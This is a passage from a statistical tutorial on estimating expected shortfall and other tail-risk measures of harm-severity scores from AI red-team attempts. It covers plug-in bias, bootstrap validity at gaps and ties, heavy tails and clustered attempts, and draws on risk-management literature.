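Ignoring the order of attempts is a strong assumption. Aichele and colleagues observe that it implicitly treats the draws as independent, and a red team whose attackers improve over time may have reason to weight later attempts differently.

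An estimator of a coherent measure need not be coherent. A common way to estimate ES is to fit a curve to the tail and calculate ES from the curve. Aichele and colleagues did this with the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme losses, using 250 daily returns for each of 100 stock portfolios. They estimated the 2.5% ES of every portfolio and every pair. In 8.7% of the pairs, the estimate for the combined portfolio exceeded the sum of the two separate estimates, which cannot happen with true ES. For one pair, the separate estimates were 0.053 and 0.048, a sum of 0.101, but the combined estimate was 0.124. A developer who estimated severity in the same way could find that two systems are each within their own limit but together exceed the combined limit.

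Assuming that scores are normally distributed breaks monotonicity instead. At alpha = 1%, the resulting estimator is the mean plus about 2.66 standard deviations, so it fails in the same way as the mean plus two standard deviations.

Aichele and colleagues argue that sound financial properties should come first, because a bank uses the estimate to set its reserves. Their argument is weaker for a red team that mainly wants to know how harmful a system is. Coherence doesn't make an estimator accurate. The sample mean and the highest score are both coherent estimators, but would usually be poor estimates of the 5% ES. Even sensible coherent estimators of the same ES differ. The table gives three estimates of the 2.5% ES for the 100 attempts and results from the paper's simulations, which drew samples of 250 from a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with five degrees of freedom).

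| Estimator | Estimate for the 100 attempts | Root mean squared error in simulation | Bias in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, counting half of the third-worst score | 8.6 | 16.7% | −1.8% |
| Average of the two worst scores | 9.0 | 17.1% | −0.8% |
| Formula with extra weight on the worst score | 9.1 | 19.9% | +3.6% |

The errors and biases are percentages of the true ES. In the simulations, the middle estimator averaged the six worst of 250 scores. The plug-in estimate had the smallest error but tended to be too low. An evaluator who would rather overstate harm than understate it could reasonably choose the formula that puts extra weight on the worst score, despite its larger error.

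## How accurate is the plug-in estimate when attempts are independent?

The plug-in estimate of the 5% ES from the 100 attempts is 7.2. Most theorems about its accuracy assume that every attempt is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, scored the same way. Red teams rarely work like this, so the theorems provide a baseline.

When attempts are independent, the plug-in estimate is consistent: it converges to the true ES as the number of attempts, n, grows. *Non-asymptotic rates for the estimation of risk measures* (Bartl and Tangpi, 2020) proves this for bounded losses, which covers any severity scale with a top score. Consistency doesn't determine how large the error is after, say, 100 attempts.

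### The standard error

The central limit theorem for ES gives an approximate answer. When n is large, the error of the plug-in estimate is roughly normal, with mean zero and variance

Var(max(X − q, 0)) / (alpha² × n)

where q is the quantile q(1 − alpha). This variance comes from the minimum formula for ES. With the threshold c fixed at q, the formula's value on a sample is an ordinary average of the terms q + max(X − q, 0)/alpha, one per attempt, and the variance of that average is the expression above. The team doesn't know q and has to use the sample's own quantile, but this costs little. The formula is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the threshold causes a much smaller error in the total.

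Zwingmann and Holzmann (2016), in *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall*, show that the accuracy of the ES estimate depends little on the accuracy of the quantile estimate. If the density of the scores falls to zero quadratically at the quantile, the error of the estimated quantile shrinks only as n^(−1/6), but the error of the estimated ES still shrinks as n^(−1/2) and is normal in the limit.

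They also point out that using the estimated quantile can be more accurate than using the true one. Suppose the red team knew that the true quantile was 4 and divided the sum of all scores above 4 by 5, the expected number of such scores. The standard error would be about 3.2, because some samples contain three such scores and others eight. The plug-in estimate always averages five scores, which halves the standard error.

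Five of the 100 attempts score above 4, by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 points. The variance of the excess over all 100 attempts is 0.634, so the standard error of ES is √0.634/(0.05 × 10), or 1.59. The standard error of the mean score is only 0.18. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the ES estimate runs from 4.1 to 10.3, past the top of the scale. Reducing the standard error of ES to half a point would take about 1,000 attempts.

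A smaller alpha makes the estimate less certain. According to a table in Bartl and Eckstein, lowering alpha from 10% to 1% multiplies the standard error by 2.4 for normally distributed scores and by 5.5 for lognormal scores, which have a longer upper tail.

### Ties are harmless, gaps are not

The theorem has two conditions. The scores above the quantile must have finite variance, which always holds on a scale with a top score. The quantile function q(u) must also be continuous at u = 1 − alpha, and this can fail on a rating scale.

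Continuity fails when the level 1 − alpha falls exactly where one score ends and the next begins. Suppose that 90% of outputs score below 4, 5% score exactly 4, and the rest score 5 or more. Then q(u) jumps from 4 to 5 at u = 0.95, so continuity fails if alpha is 5%. Ties alone don't cause the violation. If alpha is 7%, the 93% quantile is 4, and so are the quantiles just above and below it, so q(u) is continuous there.

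The difference is easy to see in a system whose outputs score either 0 or 10. The table shows the estimated 5% ES for such a system in samples of 100.

| Share of outputs scoring 10 | True ES | Average estimate | Behaviour of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 3.96 | Two points for each 10 found, up to five of them |
| 5% (gap) | 10 | 8.3 | Exactly 10 in 56% of samples, lower in the rest |
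| 10% | 10 | 9.9 | Exactly 10 in 98% of samples |

In the middle row the estimate can be too low but never too high, so its error cannot be normally distributed. The variance formula also doesn't give a single standard error. It gives 4.4 with the threshold at the bottom of the gap and 0 with the threshold at the top.

*Statistical inference and hypotheses testing of risk averse stochastic programs* (Guigues, Krätschmer and Shapiro, 2016) derives the correct limit assuming only that the scores have finite variance, so the result covers rating scales. When there is a gap, every threshold from one end of it to the other minimises the true formula. The sample's minimum is at the upper end if more than 5% of the sample scores above the gap, and at the lower end if less than 5% does. The error therefore behaves like the smaller of two correlated normal variables, one for each end, and its average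 is below zero.

The 100 attempts have this problem because exactly 95 of them scored 4 or less and none scored between 4 and 5. The standard error is 1.59 if the threshold is 4 and 1.23 if it is 5. If the system's true distribution had the same shares as the sample, the limit would have a standard error of about 1.41 and a downward shift of 0.17. A team that must report one standard error can reasonably choose 1.59, the most cautious of the three.

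In samples of 100, the share of outputs above 4 has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. If the true share is anywhere between about 3% and 7%, many samples will therefore fall on each side of the 5% boundary, and the estimates will behave much as they would with a real gap. More attempts eventually solve the problem unless the true share is exactly 5%, which would be a strange coincidence.

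On a scale with decimals, the jump becomes a steep climb. Bartl and Eckstein call the maximum slope of q(u) near 1 − alpha L, and they write σ for the standard deviation of the excess over q, divided by alpha. They prove that for some distributions the typical error is at least of the order of

σ/√n + L/n

The central limit theorem describes only the first term. The second, which they say earlier work had overlooked, can dominate until n is large compared with L²/σ². Suppose only 0.2% of outputs score between 4 and 5, around the 95% level. With fewer than roughly 12,000 attempts, the sampled share above that level has a standard deviation of more than 0.2 percentage points, so sampling error can easily move the estimated 95% level from one side of this region to the other.

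### Why the estimate is too low on average

The plug-in estimate of ES is biased downward whatever the distribution, which follows from the minimum formula. In any sample, the estimate is the formula's minimum over all thresholds, so it can't exceed the formula's value at the true quantile q. That value is an average over independent attempts, and its expected value is the true ES. The expected value of the plug-in estimate therefore can't exceed the true ES.

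Bartl and Tangpi give a version of this argument that extends to other measures. For a fixed threshold, the formula is linear in the distribution, so if half of a system's outputs come from one distribution and half from another, the formula's value is halfway between its values for the two. ES is the minimum of the formula over thresholds, and a minimum of linear functions is concave, so ES is concave in the distribution. By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a concave function is at most its value at the average. The sample's distribution equals the true distribution on average, so the average plug-in ES is at most the true ES.

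Concavity here means that a mixture of two distributions never has an ES below the average of their two ES values. A system that always scores 0 has an ES of 0, and one that always scores 10 has an ES of 10. If a coin toss decides which of them answers each prompt, the 5% ES is 10, above the average of 5. Acciaio and Svindland (2013), in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*, explain that mixing distributions adds a source of risk, whereas adding up the losses on different investments can spread risk.

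The bias can be calculated for a known distribution. If the shares in the 100 attempts matched the true distribution, the true ES would be 7.2, but plug-in estimates from new samples of 100 would average about 6.9. The gap between 4 and 5 accounts for more than half of this bias. With samples of 1,000, the estimates would be too low by only about 0.06 on average. Heavier tails increase the bias. *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2020) finds that the usual estimators understate risk in small heavy-tailed samples, and that ES needs a larger correction than the quantile does.

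The downward bias of 0.3 is usually unimportant for a single estimate, which has a standard error of about 1.4, but averaging many estimates doesn't reduce it. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 attempts in each of 50 harm categories, all with this same distribution, and averages the 50 estimates. The standard error of the average is about 0.2, which is smaller than the bias. The bias also gives an advantage to developers who test less. By the same concavity argument, adding attempts can never lower the expected estimate, so the same system will on average look at least as harmful after 1,000 attempts as after 100. Comparisons between systems should therefore use equal numbers of attempts or correct for the bias.

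The plug-in estimate of any spectral measure is also never too high on average. A spectral measure is a weighted average of ES values with fixed weights, and the plug-in estimate of each ES value is too low on average, except for the mean, where it is exactly right on average.

### When the measure is a maximum

This argument fails for the largest of several spectral measures, because a maximum of concave functions need not be concave. Bartl and Tangpi, citing Acciaio and Svindland, report that concavity always holds for law-invariant measures that are comonotonic additive, as spectral measures are, but not for all law-invariant measures. The plug-in estimate of each measure tends to be too low, while taking the maximum favours whichever estimate is high by chance. Either effect can be larger, so the estimate of the maximum can be too low or too high on average.

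The plug-in estimate can be biased upward for the panel from the previous section, in which one evaluator wanted the 10% ES and the other wanted the average of the 5% and 20% ES. Suppose a system scores 10 on one output in fifteen and 0 on the rest. Both evaluators' measures then equal 6.67. In samples of 100, the first evaluator's estimate averages 6.54 and the second's averages 6.33, both too low. But the larger of the two estimates in each sample averages 6.95, which is too high.

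*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) finds a purely upward bias in a related setting. It expresses a coherent measure as a worst case over weightings that are fixed before sampling. The estimate for each weighting is then unbiased, so the bias comes only from the maximisation. ES can also be expressed as a worst case over weightings, but the plug-in estimate requires the weights to add up to 1 in every sample, which fixed weightings don't guarantee. So the direction of the bias depends on the estimator as well as the measure.

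A tie between evaluators also changes the limit distribution. Belomestny and Krätschmer (2012), in *Central limit theorems for law-invariant coherent risk measures*, prove that for a broad class of these measures, the error multiplied by √n converges to the maximum of a family of correlated normal variables, one for each spectral measure that attains the maximum under the true distribution. The limit is normal if only one measure attains that maximum, but generally not if several tie.

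In the example, the two evaluators' measures tie. If a large sample contains one percentage point more 10s than expected, the first evaluator's measure determines the estimate, which rises by 1 point. With one percentage point fewer, the second evaluator's measure determines the estimate, which falls by only a quarter of a point. The resulting upward bias shrinks at the same rate as the standard error, so it never becomes negligible by comparison. Near-ties have the same effect until the sample is large enough to distinguish the two measures.

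Belomestny and Krätschmer allow a finite number of tied scores, but require a positive density everywhere between them. This excludes a pure rating scale, which has no scores between 4 and 5. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2014), in *Quasi-Hadamard differentiability of general risk functionals and its application*, prove a similar theorem by showing that the measures change smoothly enough when the distribution changes slightly. Their general result has the same restriction, but their result for spectral measures has the much weaker condition that no gap falls at a level where the weight function jumps.

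This is a practical reason to prefer smooth weights. The weight function for ES jumps at 1 − alpha, but the exponential weight function has no jumps, so a gap cannot disturb its limit. With k = 20, the exponential measure of the 100 attempts is 6.0, with a standard error of about 1.0, and we don't have to choose between the ends of a gap. The weight function for half the 5% ES plus half the 20% ES jumps at two levels, and a gap at either can disturb the limit.

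Ties cause problems for some measures. Guigues and colleagues show this for the mean plus the average excess over the mean. The plug-in estimate of this measure has a normal limiting distribution if no group of outputs scores exactly the mean, but the limit can be non-normal if one does. The mean of the 100 attempts is 0.76, which no output can score on a scale of whole numbers.

Some coherent measures are much harder to estimate than ES. For bounded losses, Bartl and Tangpi prove that the average error of the ES estimate is at most a constant divided by √n, so quadrupling the number of attempts halves the bound. For other law-invariant measures, the guaranteed rate depends on how heavy-tailed a loss can be before the measure becomes infinite. If the measure is finite for every loss whose probability of exceeding t falls at least as fast as t^(−r), for some r above 1, the bound shrinks as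 n^(−1/(2r)). At r = 2, halving the bound takes sixteen times as many attempts. Bartl and Tangpi also construct a coherent measure with no rate of this kind, even for systems with only two possible scores.

A measure is harder to estimate the more closely it resembles the highest possible score, because a sample can easily miss rare outputs that barely affect the mean but determine the maximum. If an evaluator who insists on a tiny alpha joins a panel, the panel's measure therefore becomes harder to estimate as well as more severe.

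### Heavy tails and an estimator built from blocks

The Pareto distribution is a standard model for insurance claims, in which the chance of a loss above t falls as t^(−λ). Bartl and Eckstein show that for Pareto losses with λ above 2, the chance that the plug-in estimate is off by a given amount falls no faster than n^(−(λ − 1)) as n grows. This is much slower than the exponential fall that would occur if errors followed the normal approximation exactly. When λ is close to 2, ten times as much data reduces the chance of a large error by a factor of only about ten.

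A single draw can cause such an error. Each loss in the tail has a weight of 1/(alpha × n) in the plug-in estimate, so one loss greater than alpha × n × t pushes the estimate above t on its own. A larger sample reduces the weight of each loss, but it also gives more chances to draw a very large one.

In one simulation, Bartl and Eckstein drew 3,250 losses from a Pareto distribution with λ = 2.2, estimated the 10% ES, and repeated this a million times. The true value was about 5.2. In 13,637 runs, the plug-in estimate was off by more than 1, and its largest value across all runs was 98.98. Their own estimator was off by that much in 1,568 runs, and its largest value was 7.83.

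That estimator works as follows:

1. Compute the plug-in ES of the whole sample.
2. Split the sample into blocks, here 13 blocks of 250, and compute the plug-in ES of each.
3. Find the median and the 60% quantile of the block estimates.
4. Report the whole-sample ES if it lies between these two numbers, and otherwise whichever of the two is closer.

An enormous loss can distort only the block that contains it, so it barely moves the median of the block estimates. The range extends above the median because block estimates are usually skewed by a few very high values, so their median alone would tend to be too low. Bartl and Eckstein prove that the estimator's chance of a large error falls exponentially even for heavy-tailed losses with finite variance. Their proof requires q(u) to have no jumps and a bounded slope between u = 1 − 2 × alpha and u = 1 − alpha/2, which is a stronger condition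 than continuity at 1 − alpha. The estimator also tolerates a small number of falsified scores.

The plug-in estimate needs much less correction when the severity scale ends at 10. One attempt in a sample of 100 can change the 5% ES by at most 2 points, and Bartl and Tangpi prove that for bounded losses the estimate's chance of a large error already falls exponentially with sample size. Heavy tails become a concern when severity has no ceiling, as when a team measures harm in money lost or people affected.

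In that case, clipping can hide a rare, severe loss, which is a drawback for safety work. Suppose losses from the 100 attempts have no upper limit, and a team splits the attempts into five blocks of 20, with one of the five worst attempts in each. The 5% ES of a block of 20 is its highest score, so the block estimates are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. Their median is 7 and their 60% quantile is 7.4. The whole-sample estimate of 7.2 lies between them, so clipping leaves it unchanged. If the worst attempt had caused a loss of 100 instead of 10, the plug-in estimate would be 25.2, but the clipped estimate would be only 7.4.

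An insurer who knows that losses follow a Pareto distribution can reasonably regard 25.2 as a fluke. A red team usually doesn't know how its losses are distributed, and the loss of 100 may be its most important finding. Clipping is easier to justify when the extreme score might be a judge's mistake, but a team can check this by reading the output. If the score is genuine, the team should report the output itself and give the plug-in estimate alongside any clipped one.

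The mathematical guarantee also requires far more attempts than most red-team samples contain. With the constants in Bartl and Eckstein's proof, it requires more than 100,000 attempts at alpha = 5%, although they expect that better constants are possible and their simulations show gains with far fewer. With 250 observations and alpha = 1%, only two or three scores fall in the tail. They conclude that any method relying on the data alone must fail in that case, and they suggest adding assumptions about the tail's shape. The 100 attempts leave five scores in the tail, which is not much better.

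## When is a bootstrap interval valid for independent attempts?

Resampling the 100 attempts gives a 95% percentile interval of 4.4 to 9.2 for the 5% ES. The normal approximation gave 4.1 to 10.3. The bootstrap limits stay within the severity scale and don't require a formula for the standard error, but neither property guarantees 95% coverage.

### Consistency

A red team would like to know how far its estimate is likely to fall from the true ES. It can't observe that error, so the bootstrap substitutes one it can observe, the distance between each resampled estimate and the original 7.2. The bootstrap is consistent if, as n grows, the distribution of

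√n × (resampled estimate − sample estimate)

approaches the same limit as the distribution of

√n × (sample estimate − true ES)

The factor √n stops both errors from shrinking to zero.

Consistency most directly justifies an interval that reverses the resampled errors. The low end of the resampled estimates, 4.4, is 2.8 below the original estimate of 7.2. If the original estimate could equally be 2.8 below the truth, the upper limit should be 7.2 + 2.8, or 10.0. The high end is 2.0 above the original estimate, so the lower limit should be 7.2 − 2.0, or 5.2. The percentile interval does not reverse the errors, so the usual argument for it also requires a symmetric limit distribution, such as the normal.

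The usual way to prove consistency is the functional delta method, which treats ES as a function of the whole distribution of scores. On a scale from 0 to 10, that distribution is eleven shares, one per score. The bootstrap works for the shares, meaning that resampled shares vary around the sample's shares much as the sample's shares vary around the true ones. If ES depends smoothly on the shares, a small change in each share changes ES by a fixed multiple of that change. The same multiples convert both the resampling error and the sampling error in the shares into errors in ES, so the bootstrap works for ES too.

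At alpha = 7%, for example, the 100 attempts have an ES of 6.29. Moving one percentage point of outputs from a score of 0 to a score of 10 raises ES by (10 − 4)/7, or 0.86, because the new 10 replaces a 4 in the tail.

When losses have no upper limit, a tiny change in the distribution function can change ES a lot. Moving one output in a million to a loss of a billion, for example, adds about 20,000 to the 5% ES. Beutner and Zähle (2016), in *Functional delta-method for the bootstrap of uniformly quasi-Hadamard differentiable functionals*, address this by giving differences between distributions more weight the further out they occur. They also require the smooth approximation to hold at distributions near the true one, because the bootstrap draws from the sample's distribution.

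For independent data, the ordinary bootstrap is provably consistent for ES under two conditions. First, the scores must have a finite moment of order slightly above two, which always holds on a scale with a top score. Second, the distribution function must have no flat stretch at the level 1 − alpha, because that would create a jump in the quantile function there. The result also covers the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives each attempt a random positive weight instead of a whole number of copies.

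The theorem does not require a positive density at the quantile. Zwingmann and Holzmann report that the bootstrap appeared consistent for ES in simulations even when the density was irregular at the quantile, but they do not print the results. The ordinary bootstrap of the quantile itself fails in such cases.

### When the true distribution sits on a kink

On a rating scale, ES is piecewise linear in the score probabilities, with a kink wherever the share of outputs above some score is exactly alpha. This is the gap described in the previous section. The system whose outputs score 10 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise is at such a kink, because the 5% ES rises with the share of 10s until that share reaches 5%, then stays at 10.

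The true distribution is exactly at the kink, but the sample usually falls to one side of it. The plug-in estimate is exactly 10 in 56% of samples of 100, and the bootstrap should reproduce that percentage. Instead, the percentage of resampled estimates that are exactly 10 depends on how many 10s the team happened to find. It is 84% when the sample contains seven 10s and only 18% when it contains three. A larger sample doesn't help, because the sample's distance from the kink and the spread of the resamples shrink at the same rate.

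Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, give a general rule for this. If the errors in the underlying quantities, here the shares, are normal in the limit, the ordinary bootstrap is consistent for a function of those quantities if and only if the function is fully differentiable at their true values. It fails at a kink, where the function has a slope in each direction but the slopes don't match. A limit distribution that isn't normal is therefore a sign that the bootstrap has failed. Fang and Santos credit Lutz Dümbgen with a more general test, from 1993, that does not need normality. The test is whether the distribution of the error would keep its shape if the starting point moved slightly, as it does when the bootstrap starts from the sample instead of the true values.

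An interval can still have good coverage when the bootstrap is inconsistent. In the 5% example, the 95% percentile interval covers the true ES of 10 in 96% of samples of 100, because its upper limit is 10 whenever the sample contains at least two 10s. The reversed interval covers it in only 88%. With two possible scores, the estimate never falls as the number of 10s rises, so percentile limits for that number convert directly into percentile limits for the estimate. There is no similar guarantee with more than two possible scores.

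A tie in a Kusuoka supremum creates another kink, for example when two evaluators' measures are equal under the true distribution. Fang and Santos use the larger of two means as an example, and the bootstrap's error is easy to calculate in that case.

Suppose a team tests two harm categories separately and reports the higher of the two ES estimates. The true values are equal, both samples are large, and neither has a gap. For a single category, the share of resampled estimates that fall below the truth is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The percentile interval lies entirely above the truth when this share is below 0.025, which happens in 2.5% of samples.

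When two categories are tied, a resampled maximum falls below the truth only if both categories' resampled estimates do. The share of resampled maxima below the truth is therefore the product of two independent random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. If this product is below 0.025, the whole 95% interval lies above the truth, which happens with probability 0.025 × (1 + ln 40), or 11.7%. The interval almost never lies entirely below the truth, so it covers the truth about 88% of the time. With five tied categories, coverage falls to about 31%. More attempts per category would not raise either figure. The problem is milder for evaluators who apply different weights to one sample, because the errors in their estimates are correlated.

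### When a few attempts decide everything

The bootstrap fails in a different way when the variance is infinite, as Krishna Athreya showed for the mean in 1987. Suppose a team measures harm in money and the chance of a loss above t falls as t^(−1.5), which makes the variance infinite. As n increases, the largest of n losses grows about as fast as the error in their sum, so a single attempt accounts for much of that error.

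The attempt with the largest loss appears about once per resample on average, but it is missing from 37% of resamples and appears at least twice in 26%. The bootstrap distribution therefore depends on the size of this one loss, and another sample would have a quite different largest loss. This remains true however many attempts the team makes. Expected shortfall has the same problem as the mean because it is an average over the same extreme losses. A severity scale that stops at 10 prevents this problem.

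The bootstrap also fails for a measure that puts weight on the sample's highest score. Peter Bickel and David Freedman gave a well-known example in 1981. With any sample of reasonable size, about 63% of resamples contain the highest score and so have exactly the same maximum as the original sample. If scores vary continuously, the real error of the sample maximum is not concentrated at a single value in this way. The sample maximum is also always below the highest possible score, and no resample can exceed the sample maximum, so a percentile interval never reaches the highest possible score.

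A fixed alpha avoids this failure in large enough samples, because the number of attempts in the tail grows with the sample. But with 100 attempts, the plug-in ES is just the highest score at alpha = 1%, and the average of the five highest at 5%, which is not much better.

### Small samples where the theory holds

Each resample of the 100 attempts omits the only attempt that scored 10 with probability 0.99^100, or 0.37. The number of draws that come from the five worst attempts follows a binomial distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2.2. In 44% of resamples, fewer than five draws come from these attempts, so milder scores fill the rest of the tail. This variation is legitimate because another red-team sample would also contain more or fewer severe outputs. But the resamples can't include severe outputs that the team might have found instead.

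Resampling also repeats the plug-in estimate's downward bias. For the 100 attempts, the resampled estimates average about 6.9, 0.3 below the original 7.2. If the original estimate is also about 0.3 too low on average, the percentile interval is centred about 0.6 too low. Its upper limit, which matters most for a safety claim, therefore tends to be too low. Adding 0.3 to the estimate would correct the average bias. *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* proposes a related bootstrap correction for banks, though it defines bias by whether the estimated reserve makes a bank's position acceptable.

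These problems can be serious even when the bootstrap is consistent. Consider a system that scores 10 on 1% of outputs, 2 on 10% and 0 on the rest. Its true 5% ES is 3.6. The scores are bounded and there is no gap at the 95% level, so Beutner and Zähle's theorem applies. The coverage of the 95% percentile interval can be worked out from binomial probabilities:

| Attempts | Expected number of 10s | Coverage |
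|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 63.3% |
| 200 | 2 | 86.5% |
| 500 | 5 | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 96.4% |

With 100 attempts, 37% of samples contain no 10. No resample from such a sample can have an ES above 2, so the interval misses 3.6 however many resamples the team draws. The interval lies wholly above the true ES in fewer than one sample in a thousand, so nearly all its misses are too low. In this example, the lower limit is therefore much more reliable as a minimum for the system's harmfulness than the upper limit is as a maximum.

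### What simulations found

In *Empirical likelihood for value-at-risk and expected shortfall* (2008), Baysal and Staum used financial examples to compare intervals from the bootstrap, from empirical likelihood, and from an extension of earlier work in robust statistics. Coverage was close to the stated level in large samples but noticeably below it with fewer than roughly 500 observations. Empirical likelihood had the highest coverage at moderate sample sizes.

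Empirical likelihood changes the weights on the observed scores instead of redrawing them. For each candidate value of ES, it finds the weights closest to equal that would give the sample that ES, and it rejects the candidate if the weights have to be too uneven. The interval still stays within the range of the observed scores. For some candidates, no suitable weights exist. Yan and Zhang (2017) studied an adjusted version in which a solution always exists. In their simulations, its confidence regions for the quantile and ES had higher coverage than the original method's.

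Christoffersen and Gonçalves (2004), in *Estimation Risk in Financial Risk Management*, simulated daily losses whose volatility changed over time and built 90% intervals for the next day's 1% ES. They repeated this 5,000 times, with 999 resamples each time. With 500 days of losses, the 1% tail contains about five observations, as many as the 5% tail of 100 attempts. The table shows coverage in the case where volatility changes died out fastest, which made the losses close to independent.

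| Method | 500 days | 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 73.5% | 76.2% |
| Bootstrap after adjusting for volatility | 73.9% | 80.4% |
| Adjusted for volatility, with a power-law curve fitted to the tail | 76.0% | 82.9% |
| Adjusted for volatility, with the tail's true shape known | 90.6% | 90.1% |

All four intervals should have 90% coverage. The losses weren't fully independent, so changing volatility could explain some of the ordinary bootstrap's undercoverage. But with 500 days of data, adjusting for volatility barely helped, whereas knowing the tail's true shape restored the coverage. Most of the undercoverage at that sample size therefore seems to come from too little information about the tail. Christoffersen and Gonçalves suspect that bias in the ES estimates is responsible.

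The position of the ordinary bootstrap's intervals fits this explanation. With 500 days, the average estimate was 3.87 and the average limits were 3.11 and 4.51, so the interval extended further down than up. A sample from a long upper tail can easily miss the largest losses, so the interval should extend further up.

Not all results for ES are poor. Heinemann and Telg (2018), in *A Residual Bootstrap for Conditional Expected Shortfall*, found satisfactory average coverage in most of their simulations, including with changing volatility. They found no clear reason to prefer any of the three types of bootstrap interval they tried. Their method first estimates and removes the volatility, a step that a red team with independent attempts does not need.

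Small samples are a problem in simpler evaluations too. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that error bars based on the central limit theorem are usually much too small when a language-model benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. They recommend Bayesian methods or different frequentist ones instead. Estimating a 5% tail leaves even less data, because the tail of a 300-attempt sample contains only 15 scores.

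### What the other bootstraps repair

In *Quantifying Uncertainty*, Zrimšek and Štrumbelj (2024) compared bootstrap methods for the mean, median, standard deviation, correlation, and 5th and 95th percentiles, using samples of 4 to 256 observations from seven distributions. The double bootstrap consistently did best. They did not test ES. They expected all the methods to perform well in practice with 256 or more observations, but this seems too optimistic for a 5% ES, which averages only about 13 scores in a sample of 256.

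They also describe the cases where the bootstrap fails in theory as pathological and of limited practical importance. This may be right for the statistics they studied, but a rating scale has a gap between every pair of neighbouring scores, and a team that reports its worst category may well have two categories that nearly tie. Either can distort an interval in a sample of 100, even when the match is only approximate.

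The double bootstrap tests an interval's coverage by simulation and then adjusts the interval. It treats the sample as the true distribution, so the true ES is the sample's ES, 7.2. It draws many resamples, builds a bootstrap interval from each by resampling again, and counts how many of these intervals contain 7.2. If only 85% of nominal 95% intervals contain it, the method widens the original interval by using a higher nominal level. With 1,000 resamples at each level, this takes a million calculations, which run quickly because nobody has to query the model again. The adjustment depends on the sample, so if a team has found no 10s, the double bootstrap calibrates its interval for a system that never produces one.

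The studentised bootstrap corrects for a standard error that varies from sample to sample. For each resample, it divides the difference between the resampled and original estimates by the resample's own standard error. The lower limit of the interval is the original estimate minus the original standard error times the upper percentile of these ratios, and the upper limit uses the lower percentile in the same way. This matters for ES because samples that miss the severe outputs tend to have both a low estimate and a small standard error, so an ordinary interval is too short when the estimate is too low.

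With only five tail scores, though, the studentised ratios are unstable. If a resample's six highest scores are one 6 and five 4s, its ES is 4.4 and its standard error is only 0.40, so it lies seven of its own standard errors below the original estimate of 7.2. Enough resamples resemble this one to push the upper limit for the 100 attempts above 10, the top of the scale. The team would then have to report 10 as its upper limit, which is probably fair with so little data but rules out nothing. In their review of earlier studies, Zrimšek and Štrumbelj found that the studentised bootstrap did best for the mean.

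The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval uses the same resampled estimates but takes its limits from different percentiles. The choice of percentiles depends on the share of resampled estimates below the original estimate and on how skewed the influence of individual attempts is. For the 100 attempts, the upper limit moves from the 97.5th percentile to beyond the 99th, and the interval changes from 4.4–9.2 to one that runs from about 5 to at least 9.6. The upper limit therefore depends on resamples that drew the attempt scored 10 four or more times. Zrimšek and Štrumbelj note that BCa is the most common recommendation in the literature, but that some studies found it performed badly in small samples.

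None of these three methods removes a kink, but the m-out-of-n bootstrap can correct the failure a kink causes. It draws resamples of a smaller size m, which must grow with n but slowly enough that m/n approaches zero. Smaller resamples vary more, so the sample's distance from the kink becomes negligible compared with their spread. The bootstrap then behaves as if it had started on the kink. The same idea can repair the failures for infinite variance and the sample maximum.

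Subsampling draws the m attempts without replacement. Each subsample is then a real sample of size m from the true distribution, so the method requires little more than that a limit distribution exists. Zwingmann and Holzmann cite a proof that subsampling works for quantiles in cases where the ordinary bootstrap fails.

To convert the spread at size m to the spread at size n, both methods need to know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows. For ES with finite variance the conversion factor is √(m/n), but with infinite variance the rate depends on the unknown tail. The user also has to choose m, and smaller resamples leave fewer scores in the tail, although both methods are designed for large samples. If a team draws 20 of the 100 attempts with replacement, the 5% ES of each resample is its single highest score, whereas the ES of the full sample averages five scores. About 36% of these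 resamples contain none of the five worst attempts, compared with 0.6% of full-size resamples.

Fang and Santos handle kinks without shrinking the resamples. They use the ordinary bootstrap for the underlying quantities, where it works, and separately estimate how the final measure responds to changes in them. For a panel of two evaluators, the team could treat the two measures as tied when their estimates differ by less than some tolerance. It would then use the larger of the two resampled errors if the measures are tied, and the resampled error of the higher measure otherwise. The tolerance must shrink as the sample grows, but more slowly than the standard error, which still leaves a wide range of possible tolerances at n = 100.

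A team with 100 independent attempts can reasonably use the double bootstrap or BCa for a rough interval, preferably after checking its coverage on invented systems with rare severe outputs. The team should check the lower and upper limits separately, because a method can reach 95% coverage overall with nearly all its misses on one side. For the system that scores 10 on 1% of attempts, none of these methods helps in the 37% of samples that contain only 0s and 2s.

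## What changes when attempts share prompts, templates or judges?

Red-team attempts are seldom independent. A team may fill one jailbreak template with five requests, sample several outputs from the same prompt, or score every turn of a conversation. Attackers reuse their favourite tricks, and a lenient judge gives lower scores to every output it grades. Attempts that share a template, prompt, conversation, attacker or judge form a cluster, and their scores tend to be high or low together. Attackers who learn from earlier results create another kind of dependence, which needs other methods.

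The plug-in estimate can still be consistent if the team draws templates independently from some population and keeps adding new ones. The share of attempts at each score then approaches the true share, so the sample's ES approaches the true ES. Adding outputs from the same 20 templates only makes the estimate approach the ES of those 20 templates.

The ordinary bootstrap interval, however, is too narrow, because redrawing attempts one at a time breaks up the clusters.

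### The design effect

How much too narrow depends on the size of the clusters and the correlation inside them. Suppose there are k templates with m attempts each, every score has variance σ², and two scores from the same template have correlation ρ. The sum of one template's scores has variance

m × σ² + m(m − 1) × ρσ²

because it contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. The templates are independent, so the variance of the overall mean is k times this, divided by the square of km:

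variance of the mean = σ²/(km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is the variance for km independent attempts. The bracket is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced.

With 20 templates, five attempts per template and a within-template correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 100 attempts carry as much information as about 33 independent ones. The true standard error is √3, or about 1.7, times the one calculated by assuming independence, so a nominal 95% normal interval covers the mean only about 74% of the time. More attempts per template add little information. With 100 per template, the 2,000 attempts are still equivalent to fewer than 40 independent ones.

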